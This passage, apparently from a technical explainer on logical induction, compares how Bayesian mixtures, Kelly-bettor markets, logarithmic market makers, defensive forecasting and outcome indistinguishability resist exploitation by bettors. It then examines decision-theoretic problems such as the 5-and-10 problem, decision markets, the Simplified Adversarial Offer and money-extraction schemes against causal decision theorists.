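
Restricting the class to short programs would not solve the problem with π, because a short program can calculate π's digits. A length limit also could not replace the time limit. The trader that computes today's prices contains the market's program and is only a few instructions longer. Without a time limit, a market could therefore withstand every trader up to a certain length only if its own program were at least about that long.

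Reducing the traders' time would deal with the π objection more directly. If they had only $(\log n)^k$ steps on day $n$, for some constant $k$, no known method would find the $n$th digit of π in time, so the market could leave its price at 50 cents. The traders would have to wait until day $2^n$ for the computing time they now have on day $n$.

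## How well do Bayesian mixtures, market makers and defensive forecasts resist exploitation?

Logical inductors resist a very large class of traders, but with no guarantee of how soon that resistance takes effect. Older methods of producing probabilities resist narrower classes, but most of them limit bettors' winnings from the first round onward. Their task is also easier, because the forecaster usually learns the outcome of each event before pricing the next one, whereas a logical inductor may wait a very long time for a proof or never get one.

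### Bayesian mixtures

A Bayesian mixture starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Hypothesis $i$ has a prior weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x).$$

Suppose a gambler has one dollar and bets by hypothesis $i$. In each round it divides all its money between "yes" and "no" shares in proportion to the hypothesis's probabilities. If the hypothesis gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome and the mixture priced it at $m$, the gambler's money grows by a factor of $p/m$. Over the whole sequence these factors multiply to $P_i(x)/M(x)$. Since $M(x)$ is at least $w_i P_i(x)$,

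$$\frac{P_i(x)}{M(x)} \le \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A gambler whose hypothesis has weight 1/1,000 can therefore never have more than $1,000, whatever the outcomes. As in the standard logical inductor, the limit is inversely proportional to the weight.

A market can compute the same mixture. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied bettors who follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At price $p_m$, a bettor with a higher belief $p_i$ stakes a fraction $(p_i - p_m)/(1 - p_m)$ of its wealth on the event. A bettor with a lower belief stakes $(p_m - p_i)/p_m$ against it. If the bettors' wealths $w_i$ add up to 1, their orders balance at

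$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

For example, two bettors have 50 cents each and give an event probabilities of 80 and 50 percent, so the price is 65 cents. The first stakes 21.4 cents on the event and gets about a third of a share, and the second stakes 11.5 cents against it. They end up with 61.5 and 38.5 cents if the event happens, and 28.6 and 71.4 cents if it doesn't. These amounts equal the weights that Bayes' rule would give the two hypotheses, so the next price is the mixture's next forecast.

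Total wealth stays at one dollar and no bettor can own more than all of it, so a bettor who starts with $w$ dollars can again multiply that wealth by at most $1/w$. Beygelzimer and colleagues express this as a bound on accuracy. A forecaster's log loss is the sum of $\ln(1/p)$ over all rounds, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened. The market's log loss never exceeds bettor $i$'s by more than $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that bettor's starting wealth. With 100 equally wealthy bettors, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most about 4.6, even after a million rounds.

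They also simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, bettors with beliefs near two-thirds held most of the wealth, and the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

Calculating a mixture's forecast requires a prediction from every hypothesis. This takes little computation for a short list of simple hypotheses, but a short list leaves out many patterns.

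### Patterns that the mixture leaves out

The $1/w$ bound does not cover a gambler who bets on a pattern outside the mixture. For example, suppose the mixture gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and that it lands heads 30 percent of the time, but the actual outcomes alternate between heads and tails.

The weights are equal at the start of each pair, so heads costs 50 cents. After the head, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and tails costs 42 cents. After the tail, the weights are equal again because each pair is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the mixture never improves. A gambler who bets everything on alternation multiplies its money by about 4.76 with each pair, turning $1 into about $6 million after 20 rounds.

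If the outcomes come from a fair coin instead, the weights never settle. The ratio between them is $(7/3)^d$, where $d$ is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The first hypothesis has 97 percent of the weight at $d = 4$ and 3 percent at $d = -4$. Fair tosses reach both values again and again, so nearly all the weight keeps moving from one false hypothesis to the other. If a gambler bets at the mixture's prices as if the coin were fair, the gambler's wealth grows without limit with probability 1.

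A mixture can also fail when its hypotheses contain the right pattern. Suppose that every bit in a sequence is 1, and the mixture has two hypotheses with equal weight:

- Each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses.
- Each odd-numbered bit is 1, and even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses.

Both hypotheses give each pair of bits probability 1/2, so their weights are equal again after every pair. The mixture therefore prices a 1 at 67 cents on every even-numbered bit. A gambler who bets only on those bits gains 50 percent each time and turns $1 into $3,325 in 20 bets. The copying hypothesis predicts these bits perfectly, but it keeps losing weight under Bayes' rule because its predictions about the other bits are vague.

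Letting a bettor skip some rounds fixes this. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)p_m$, where $p$ is the bettor's own probability and $p_m$ is the market price. At $\lambda = 0$, the bettor accepts the market price and bets nothing. If the bettor who expects copying does this on odd-numbered bits, it no longer loses money on them. The price of a 1 on successive even-numbered bits is then 75, 83, 90 and 94 cents, approaching a dollar.

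*Forecasting using incomplete models* generalises this idea. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, so it includes every mixture of its members. One example is the set of all distributions in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, whatever the odd-numbered bits do. The paper constructs gamblers who bet only on what the model predicts, and its forecaster sets prices against them.

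### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

A Kelly market needs bettors on both sides of each question. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, and a patron covers its losses. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes one whose maximum loss the patron can calculate in advance.

Suppose that exactly one of $N$ outcomes will occur, and let $q_i$ be the number of shares of outcome $i$ that traders hold. In the cost-function form that Nueve and Waggoner (2025), in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*, use, the market maker computes

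$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{q_i/b}.$$

A trader who changes the holdings from $q$ to $q'$ pays $C(q') - C(q)$. The price of outcome $i$ is $e^{q_i/b}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all outcomes. Traders must buy more shares to move the price by the same amount when $b$ is larger.

Before any trading, $C(0) = b \ln N$. By the end, the market maker has collected $C(q) - b \ln N$, and it owes $q_i$ dollars if outcome $i$ occurs. The sum inside the logarithm is at least $e^{q_i/b}$, so $C(q) \ge q_i$, and the loss is

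$$q_i - \bigl(C(q) - b \ln N\bigr) \le b \ln N.$$

With $b = 100$ and two outcomes, the maximum loss is $100 \ln 2$, or about $69. A trader who believes that an event has an 80 percent chance can buy 138.6 shares for $91.63, which raises the price from 50 to 80 cents. If the event happens, this trader gains $47, and a second trader who then raised the price to 99 cents gains about $21. All later traders together can gain at most about $1.

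The limit on the market maker's loss covers all traders together, however much they can compute, even if they already know the outcome. It holds even if the market maker doesn't know which outcomes are logically possible. For example, someone who opens a market on "1+1=2" at 50 cents will lose at most $69 to traders who know the statement is true.

But the limit applies to each market separately. A reasoner who opens such a market every day for the next theorem on an easily computed list can lose $69 a day forever. A trader exploits the series by buying shares of every theorem, because each new market starts at 50 cents.

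A patron can reduce the expected cost by starting from prices that match her beliefs. If outcome $i$ starts at price $p_i$, traders can win at most $b \ln(1/p_i)$ when it occurs. Hanson shows that her maximum expected payment is then $b$ times the entropy of the starting prices. A single market on every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million outcomes, but its maximum loss is $b \ln 2^{20}$, or $1,386, the same as for 20 separate markets.

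The difficulty is computing the prices. Hanson notes that updating them for combinations of events is NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method is always fast. Approximating them may be unsafe, because the loss bound assumes that the program computes $C$ exactly. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes errors in calculating probabilities as one way a market maker can become a "money pump".

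### How budgets slow the correction of prices

Limiting traders' profits does not ensure that prices become accurate. If the trader who believes the probability is 80 percent has only $20, and $b = 100$, she can raise the price from 50 cents to only 59. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) shows that with two outcomes, a trader with a limited budget always moves the prices directly towards her belief. In some markets with more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

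Several traders with small budgets can sometimes move a price as far as one trader with a large budget. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) defines a market as budget additive if two traders with the same beliefs have the same effect as one trader with their combined budget. It proves that a generalised logarithmic rule has this property under a condition on the securities' payoffs, while the quadratic rule does not. In the logarithmic example, five traders with $20 each can raise the price to 80 cents, because their combined $100 covers the $91.63 cost.

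In *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014), traders bet in a series of markets, and budgets also limit how much badly informed traders can add to the market's loss. Informed traders expect their budgets to grow until they can trade freely. Until then, the price may stay wrong even though some traders have better information.

### Defensive forecasting

A defensive forecaster chooses each probability so that a given betting strategy cannot profit. *Defensive forecasting* treats the strategy as a statistical test. The bettor, called Skeptic, starts with one dollar and may not go into debt. If Skeptic multiplies that dollar many times, the gain is evidence against the forecasts.

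Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, derive simple algorithms from this idea. In one of them, the test looks for two kinds of error: forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and errors that depend on the size of the forecast. If the past forecasts were $p_s$ and the outcomes $y_s$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), then at a new forecast $p$ the test would order

$$S(p) = \sum_s (1 + p\,p_s)(y_s - p_s)$$

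shares. Suppose there have been two rounds. The forecaster said 20 percent and the event happened, then said 70 percent and it did not. The errors are 0.8 and −0.7, so

$$S(p) = 0.8(1 + 0.2p) - 0.7(1 + 0.7p) = 0.1 - 0.33p.$$

The test would buy 0.034 shares at a forecast of 20 percent and sell 0.131 at 70 percent. It would order nothing at about 30 percent, so the forecaster chooses that forecast and the test cannot gain whether or not the event happens. When $S$ has no zero between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 or 1 prevents any gain, as in the market construction.

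This choice also limits how fast errors accumulate. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the list of features that the test examines, here $(1, p)$, and let $M$ be its greatest possible length. Write $E_T$ for the sum of $(y_t - p_t)\Phi(p_t)$ over the first $T$ rounds. Then

$$\|E_T\|^2 = \|E_{T-1}\|^2 + 2(y_T - p_T)S(p_T) + (y_T - p_T)^2\|\Phi(p_T)\|^2.$$

The forecaster's choice makes the middle term zero or negative, and the last term is at most $M^2$. The length of $E_T$ is therefore at most $M\sqrt{T}$, and the average error over $T$ rounds is at most $M/\sqrt{T}$. In this example $M = \sqrt{2}$, so the average error is below 1.5 percent after 10,000 rounds, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. Each forecast takes time roughly proportional to the number of features.

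Defensive forecasting's guarantee covers only the errors that the test measures. If the test only compares the average forecast with the frequency of the event, a forecaster can pass by repeating the previous outcome. Perdomo and Recht show that the difference after $T$ rounds is then at most $1/T$. But if the first forecast is 0 and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, every forecast is completely wrong. If a share is priced at the forecast and pays a dollar when the event happens, a trader who buys one whenever it is free gains a dollar every second round.

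More demanding tests give more useful forecasts. *Defensive forecasting* reports an experiment with a test for systematic errors near each forecast level. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost identical to those of Laplace's rule, which closely follows the frequency of ones so far. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when 1,000 zeros followed, then rose during a run of ones, but paused around 50 percent.

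A forecaster is exactly calibrated if the event happens on 30 percent of the occasions when the forecast is 30 percent, and likewise at every other level. No deterministic forecaster can achieve this on every sequence. In Philip Dawid's counterexample, the event happens if and only if its forecast is below 50 percent, as with the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$. Requiring continuous tests again removes the problem. For such tests, Perdomo and Recht obtain a total calibration error of at most $\sqrt{2T}$. By randomly rounding forecasts to a grid, they get a total error of order $T^{2/3}$ at each grid point.

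Under log loss, the same approach keeps the forecaster's average loss over $T$ rounds at most $\ln N / T$ above that of the best of $N$ experts, the same bound as for a Kelly market of $N$ equally wealthy bettors. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) proves that the method also works when experts "second-guess" the forecaster, meaning that their advice is a continuous function of the forecast. Traders in a logical inductor can respond to market prices in the same way.

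### Why explicit rates do not carry over to logical induction

Forecasts can still be exploitable when their average error tends to zero. With $M = \sqrt{2}$, the bound allows a total gain of up to $1,414 after a million rounds, and this limit keeps growing.

Merging bettors into one Skeptic, much as TradingFirm merges traders, puts a fixed limit on each bettor's wealth. Suppose each bettor starts with a dollar and never goes into debt, and Skeptic owns a share $w_i$ of bettor $i$, with the shares adding up to 1. Then bettor $i$ can never have more than $1/w_i$ dollars. This is the same limit that a Bayesian mixture gives, but it also applies to bettors who sit out some rounds or react continuously to the forecast.

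For an infinite list of tests, each test has an explicit rate, but the rates become very slow and no single rate covers every test. Suppose that test $k$ places orders of at most one share, and that the forecaster gives it weight $2^{-k}$ in the list of features. The bound on $E_T$ then implies that the average error on test $k$ is at most $2^k/\sqrt{3T}$. Reducing this bound to 1 percent takes about 13,000 rounds for the first test and $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ for the twentieth.

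Logical inductors also have to deal with delayed feedback. A defensive forecaster sees each error before its next forecast and can correct for it immediately, but a logical inductor has to wait for proofs, and there is no computable bound on how long it takes to converge.

### Forecasts that only need to pass bounded tests

A forecast can be useful even when it is far from the true probability. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to. If no efficient test can tell the two groups apart, forecasting 50 percent for everyone is the best a bounded forecaster can do. Logical inductors treat hard-to-compute digits of π the same way.

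**Outcome indistinguishability** compares real outcomes with simulated ones. A test $A$ receives a randomly chosen person $i$ and either the real outcome $o_i$ or one drawn at random from the forecast $p_i$, then outputs 1 or 0. The forecasts satisfy the definition for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two cases.

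This difference has a direct interpretation as a betting profit. Let a gambler buy $A(i,1) - A(i,0)$ shares at price $p_i$, where a negative number means selling. Its average gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A(i,1) - A(i,0))(o_i - p_i)\bigr],$$

which is exactly the difference between the two probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a gambler can make at most one cent per bet on average. That is a small error for most purposes, but someone who makes a cent on every bet for ever has unlimited profits. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) uses a stricter version for sequences, in which the total error on each test must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends work of this kind beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

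The size of the circuit a forecaster needs depends on how much access the tests have to it. Dwork and colleagues use the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. If the board sees only the forecasts for the sampled patients, a circuit of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can satisfy every test of size $s$, however complicated the real process is. If the board can query the program about any patient, up to $q$ times per test, their construction needs a circuit of size $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$.

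Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that the extra computation needed to handle queries is unavoidable. Suppose the outcomes for successive groups of people depend on functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$, each harder to compute than the one before. A test can quickly check a value of $f_2$ by querying the forecaster for several values of $f_1$. Another test can then use the forecaster's values of $f_2$ to check $f_3$, and so on. To pass all the tests, the forecaster must compute the hardest function, even though every test is fast. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of counting cliques (groups of mutually connected points in a network), they prove that the forecaster's running time can exceed any fixed polynomial in the tests' running time.

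### What efficient universal prediction requires

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture containing every program that could generate the data. A program of $s$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-s}$, so a gambler who uses that program to bet against the mixture can multiply their money by at most about $2^s$. The mixture therefore cannot leave out the right program, but no program can compute the mixture's forecasts.

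A version restricted to programs that finish within $t$ steps is computable, though the obvious method takes exponential time. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) ask when a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same aim. Its forecast distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in all but a fraction $\delta$ of rounds, for any source that an $s$-bit program can generate in $t$ steps.

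They prove that this is possible if an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within $t$ steps. One of their algorithms needs about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds. Any algorithm, even with unlimited computing time, needs at least about $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ rounds. For a 100-bit program with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, these come to about 100,000 and 11,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

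The condition implies that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, do not exist. Modern encryption depends on these functions. Encrypted output can look random to anyone without the key, even though a short, fast program produced it, and a universal predictor would learn to predict such output. So if secure cryptography is possible, no efficient predictor can learn to predict every efficiently generated source.

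Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result without that assumption. For any fixed accuracy, an efficient algorithm can predict a source if and only if an efficient method can compress each new block of its data, given the earlier blocks, almost as far as the source's randomness allows. They construct a family of polynomial-time predictors, one for each constant $c$. If some efficient algorithm can predict a source to every fixed accuracy, then so can at least one predictor in the family.

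This does not contradict the result that a predictor cannot dominate its own complexity class. Different sources may need different values of $c$, and the predictors may fail in a small fraction of rounds. Unlike a logical inductor, they also need not handle a sequence that an opponent builds from their own forecasts.

| System | Bettors covered | Most they can win | When the limit applies | Cost |
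|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | All polynomial-time traders | A finite sum each, with no common limit | No deadline | More than polynomial time |
| Bayesian mixture or Kelly market | Gamblers who follow a listed hypothesis | $1/w$ times their starting money | From the first round | One prediction per hypothesis |
| Logarithmic market maker | Everyone | $b \ln N$ in total per market, from equal prices | From the first trade | NP-complete for combinations, in the worst case |
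| Defensive forecasting with fixed features | Continuous tests built from those features | About $M/\sqrt{T}$ per round on average | From the first round | About one step per feature |
| Outcome indistinguishability, without queries | Tests of size $s$ | $\varepsilon$ per bet on average | Once the predictor is built | Circuit of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Universal predictor with time limit $t$ | Gamblers who know the source program | About $\varepsilon$ per one-share bet, in most rounds | After about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds | Polynomial in $t$ for fixed $\delta$, if time-bounded complexity is easy to approximate |

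## Can an agent with unexploitable beliefs still be exploited through its choices?

No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor through bets about what is true. But to act well, an agent also needs to know what each of its options would yield, including the ones it rejects. No bet settles what a rejected option would have yielded, so an agent with unexploitable beliefs may still choose badly forever.

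### Bets that lapse

A trader can bet on "if the agent does X, it gets Y" by combining ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent does X" costs 40 cents and a share of "the agent does X and gets Y" costs 10 cents. The second price is a quarter of the first, so the market's conditional price for Y given X is 25 cents. The trader buys one share of "the agent does X and gets Y" and covers the cost by selling a quarter of a share of "the agent does X".

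If the agent does X and gets Y, the trader collects a dollar and owes 25 cents. If the agent does X but doesn't get Y, the trader owes 25 cents and collects nothing. If the agent doesn't do X, the shares are worthless, so the trader neither gains nor loses. The market therefore loses no money on a wrong conditional price as long as the agent never does X.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that makes this kind of error every day. The agent can take either $5 or $10, and its reward is the amount it takes. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected reward conditional on each choice, and takes the option with the higher estimate. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor that makes the agent take $5 forever, even though it ought to learn to take $10.

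One trader in this inductor starts with most of the wealth. It bets that taking $5 yields $5 and that taking $10 yields nothing, and it stakes enough to set both conditional prices. The agent relies on those prices and takes the $5. The trader loses no money, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are called off, so it can do the same the next day. A better-informed trader can bet against it, but wins nothing because the agent never takes the $10.

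The ordinary prices behind this mistake are almost right. Since the agent never takes $10, each day's sentence "the agent takes $10" is refutable, and provability induction drives its price towards zero. But the conditional price is one tiny price divided by another. If "the agent takes $10" costs a hundredth of a cent, then "the agent takes $10 and gets $10" might cost either nothing or a hundredth of a cent, which makes the conditional price either zero or a dollar. A trader who bets on the difference gains at most a hundredth of a cent. If the prices shrink fast enough, these gains add up to a finite sum.

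Excessive optimism about an option doesn't last. The agent chooses the option, the conditional bets take effect, and traders can profit until the price falls. Only excessive pessimism goes untested, because it keeps the agent from choosing the option.

A commenter on the post points out that this example is easy to repair. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $10" follows from the definition of the reward, so an inductor that obeys propositional logic and gives every proved sentence a price of one dollar would get it right. The repair doesn't help an agent that has to learn from experience what its options yield. Another commenter suggests making the market always give each option some minimum probability. This fails because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, whatever probability the market gives that choice.

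### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed using conditional prices to make decisions. In a **decision market**, experts forecast what will happen under each option. The decision maker then picks the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Someone can profit by making an option look bad so that it is rejected.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. A scoring rule pays her for improving on the previous forecast for whichever option the company chooses.

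If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she reports honestly on solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar. Under the quadratic scoring rule, she expects her solar forecast to score 5/9 and the one it replaced to score 3/9, so she expects to earn 2/9. By her estimate, the company then has a 33 percent chance of profit instead of 40 percent, and it never learns that her wind forecast was false.

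Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, in which a single expert knows that one action has a 50 percent chance of success and another a 25 percent chance. The logarithmic rule gives the expert a score of $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. If the expert forecasts honestly, the decision maker takes the first action and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If the expert instead says that the first action has only a 20 percent chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The expert gains by steering the decision maker towards the worse action because its outcome is more predictable.

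Randomising the decision removes this incentive. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every forecast if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The chance is necessary because if two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will never choose, no observed outcome bears on their disagreement, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

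A positive chance is enough if the company divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the company chooses solar with a probability of 1 percent. The expert's solar score is then multiplied by 100 when she receives it, so she still expects 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9. She has no reason to influence the decision, and her false forecast about wind would now cost her 8/25 on average. But the less likely an option is to be chosen, the more the company may have to pay when it is, and this potential loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

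*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general. Hudson offers a partial solution without randomness, in which two or more experts compete and each receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. An expert who forecasts as well as the rest then gains nothing from a change in the decision. In one version, the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If everyone else undervalues the best action, an expert can get it chosen by forecasting honestly and earn money at the others' expense. Hudson's proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, and the scheme gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected actions.

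### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

So far, each option has had a definite value that the agent could learn by trying it. In other problems, an option's value depends on whether the agent chooses it. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe one such problem, the **Simplified Adversarial Offer**, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Option $a_0$ always pays 50 cents. Option $a_1$ pays a dollar if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses $a_0$, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that takes $a_1$ therefore always gets nothing.

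A common standard for learning agents is **vanishing regret**. An agent's regret is the average reward that the best fixed policy would have earned, minus the average reward the agent did earn, and the standard requires this difference to shrink to zero. No deterministic agent can meet it here. Suppose the agent chooses $a_0$ in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, earning $f/2$ on average. A policy of always taking $a_0$ would have earned $1/2$. A policy of always taking $a_1$ counts as earning $f$, because $a_1$ was worth a dollar in exactly the rounds where the agent didn't take it. The regret is therefore

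$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12, f\bigr) - \tfrac{f}{2} \;\ge\; \tfrac14.$$

| Rounds in which the agent takes $a_0$ | Average reward | "Always $a_0$" | "Always $a_1$" | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Half | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| All | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The agent that always takes $a_0$ earns as much as any deterministic agent can, yet it has twice the regret of an agent that alternates and earns half as much. All of the first agent's regret comes from dollars it could never have collected.

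An agent can fall in the middle row even when it uses the prices of a logical inductor, which no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose the agent values $a_1$ at the inductor's price for "the agent takes $a_0$ today", and takes $a_1$ only if this price is above 50 cents. That sentence then behaves like the self-referential sentences $\chi_n$, so the proportion of days on which the agent takes $a_0$ keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half. Its average reward therefore keeps returning to about 25 cents, although it could have received 50 cents every day.

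### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

The agent in the last example treats the prediction as a fact that its choice cannot change, as **causal decision theory** recommends. Under this theory, an agent judges an option only by what choosing it would cause, and a choice today cannot cause a prediction that someone made yesterday.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes how a seller could profit from such an agent. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and both know her predictions are 75 percent accurate.

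Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0 + p_1$. These probabilities add up to $1 + p_0$, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By causal reasoning, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he should buy it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing the money, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents.

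The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make this average loss certain by adding an earlier choice. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. His beliefs on Monday are coherent and he correctly predicts his own behaviour, so the loss comes from the rule that turns his beliefs into choices.

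A similar scheme uses the change in the buyer's beliefs when he acts. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes an agent who bets on an outcome as part of a choice and receives another offer immediately afterwards. In the box example, the seller could offer a ticket that pays a dollar if the box the buyer is buying contains money. He values the ticket at 50 cents or more while choosing, and at 25 cents once he knows his choice. She can sell it to him for 49 cents and buy it back for 26, so he loses 23 cents on the ticket whatever is in the box.

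Wolfgang Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends a different version of causal decision theory, in which a choice must still look best at the moment of choosing. Buying a box fails this test because the other box then looks better, and buying nothing fails because both boxes then look full. So the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he is as likely to pick the full box as the empty one and gains 50 cents on average. If she can foresee it, Schwarz says, no choice is stable, although buying nothing still seems better than buying a box.

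Schwarz's reply depends on the buyer being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to someone who has its source code. Even a buyer with a coin may still lose money, because a seller who sees him toss it could empty both boxes. Causal decision theory then advises against tossing the coin, so he buys a box and loses money as before.

### Choosing at random

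An agent can achieve vanishing regret if it can make random choices that its environment cannot predict. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the predictor would have to fix the value of $a_1$ before the agent tossed its coin. Standard learning algorithms can then bring regret to zero by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, as Chen and colleagues do, so that rarely chosen options are not underweighted. Always taking $a_0$ would earn 50 cents, so an agent with vanishing regret must earn at least that much on average in the long run.

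Random choice also solves the original 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the agent takes each amount at random on 1 percent of days and otherwise follows the market. The trader who bets that taking $10 yields nothing now loses money on the days when the agent takes $10, and the market's prices become accurate. The agent then takes $5 on only about 1 percent of days, which costs it an average of 5 cents a day, compared with the $5 a day it lost before.

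Random testing also compares policies fairly. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. Suppose the lists alternate between {0.3, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. If the agent tests the first policy only on the first list and the second policy only on the second, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. If the agent instead flips a coin to decide which policy to test, their average rewards approach 0.65 and 0.5. For any deterministic testing schedule, some sequence of problems makes a worse policy look better.

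Medical researchers randomise for the same reason. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that people with high vitamin D levels die less often partly because they are richer, thinner and healthier to begin with. A conditional price can reflect such differences even when the decision maker sometimes takes the option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a decision market would otherwise approve, which avoids adopting bad policies just to test them. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates for the approved changes may still be biased.

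### When low regret means low reward

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that computers can almost always randomise well enough. To predict the result, an adversary would need the program's source code, the exact state of the machine, and any input from outside sources such as a video feed or a hardware random number generator. The researchers still object to a theory of rational choice that depends on randomising, because an agent without a source of randomness also needs to know what to do.

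Their stronger objection is that an agent can sometimes reduce its regret only by reducing its reward. They give a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small extra gain. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option $a_1$. The predictor knows $p$ but not the outcome of the agent's random choice, and sets the payoffs at

$$a_1:\ \tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2}, \qquad\qquad a_2:\ \tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2} + \tfrac{p}{4}.$$

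Option $a_2$ always pays $p/4$ more than $a_1$, but both options pay more when the agent is likely to take $a_1$. The agent's expected reward is

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,\tfrac{p}{4},$$

which rises with $p$ all the way to 1. Its expected regret is the chance of taking $a_1$ times the amount this gives up, or $p \times p/4 = p^2/4$, which also rises with $p$.

| Probability of taking $a_1$ | Expected reward | Expected regret |
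|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always takes $a_2$ and receives the lowest possible reward. Regret compares the two payoffs at a fixed $p$, so it doesn't measure how the agent's own policy affects those payoffs.

Random exploration can mislead an agent in the same way. Garrabrant changes the 5-and-10 problem by adding a large reward for being expected to take $5. For instance, the agent might receive the amount it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes $5. An agent that takes $5 on 99 percent of days gets about $104 on those days. On the other days it explores by taking $10 and gets about $109, because those days are random and the market's probability stays near 99 percent. The agent concludes that taking $10 is better and switches. Once the market's probability that it takes $5 falls to about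 1 percent, the agent gets only about $11 a day.

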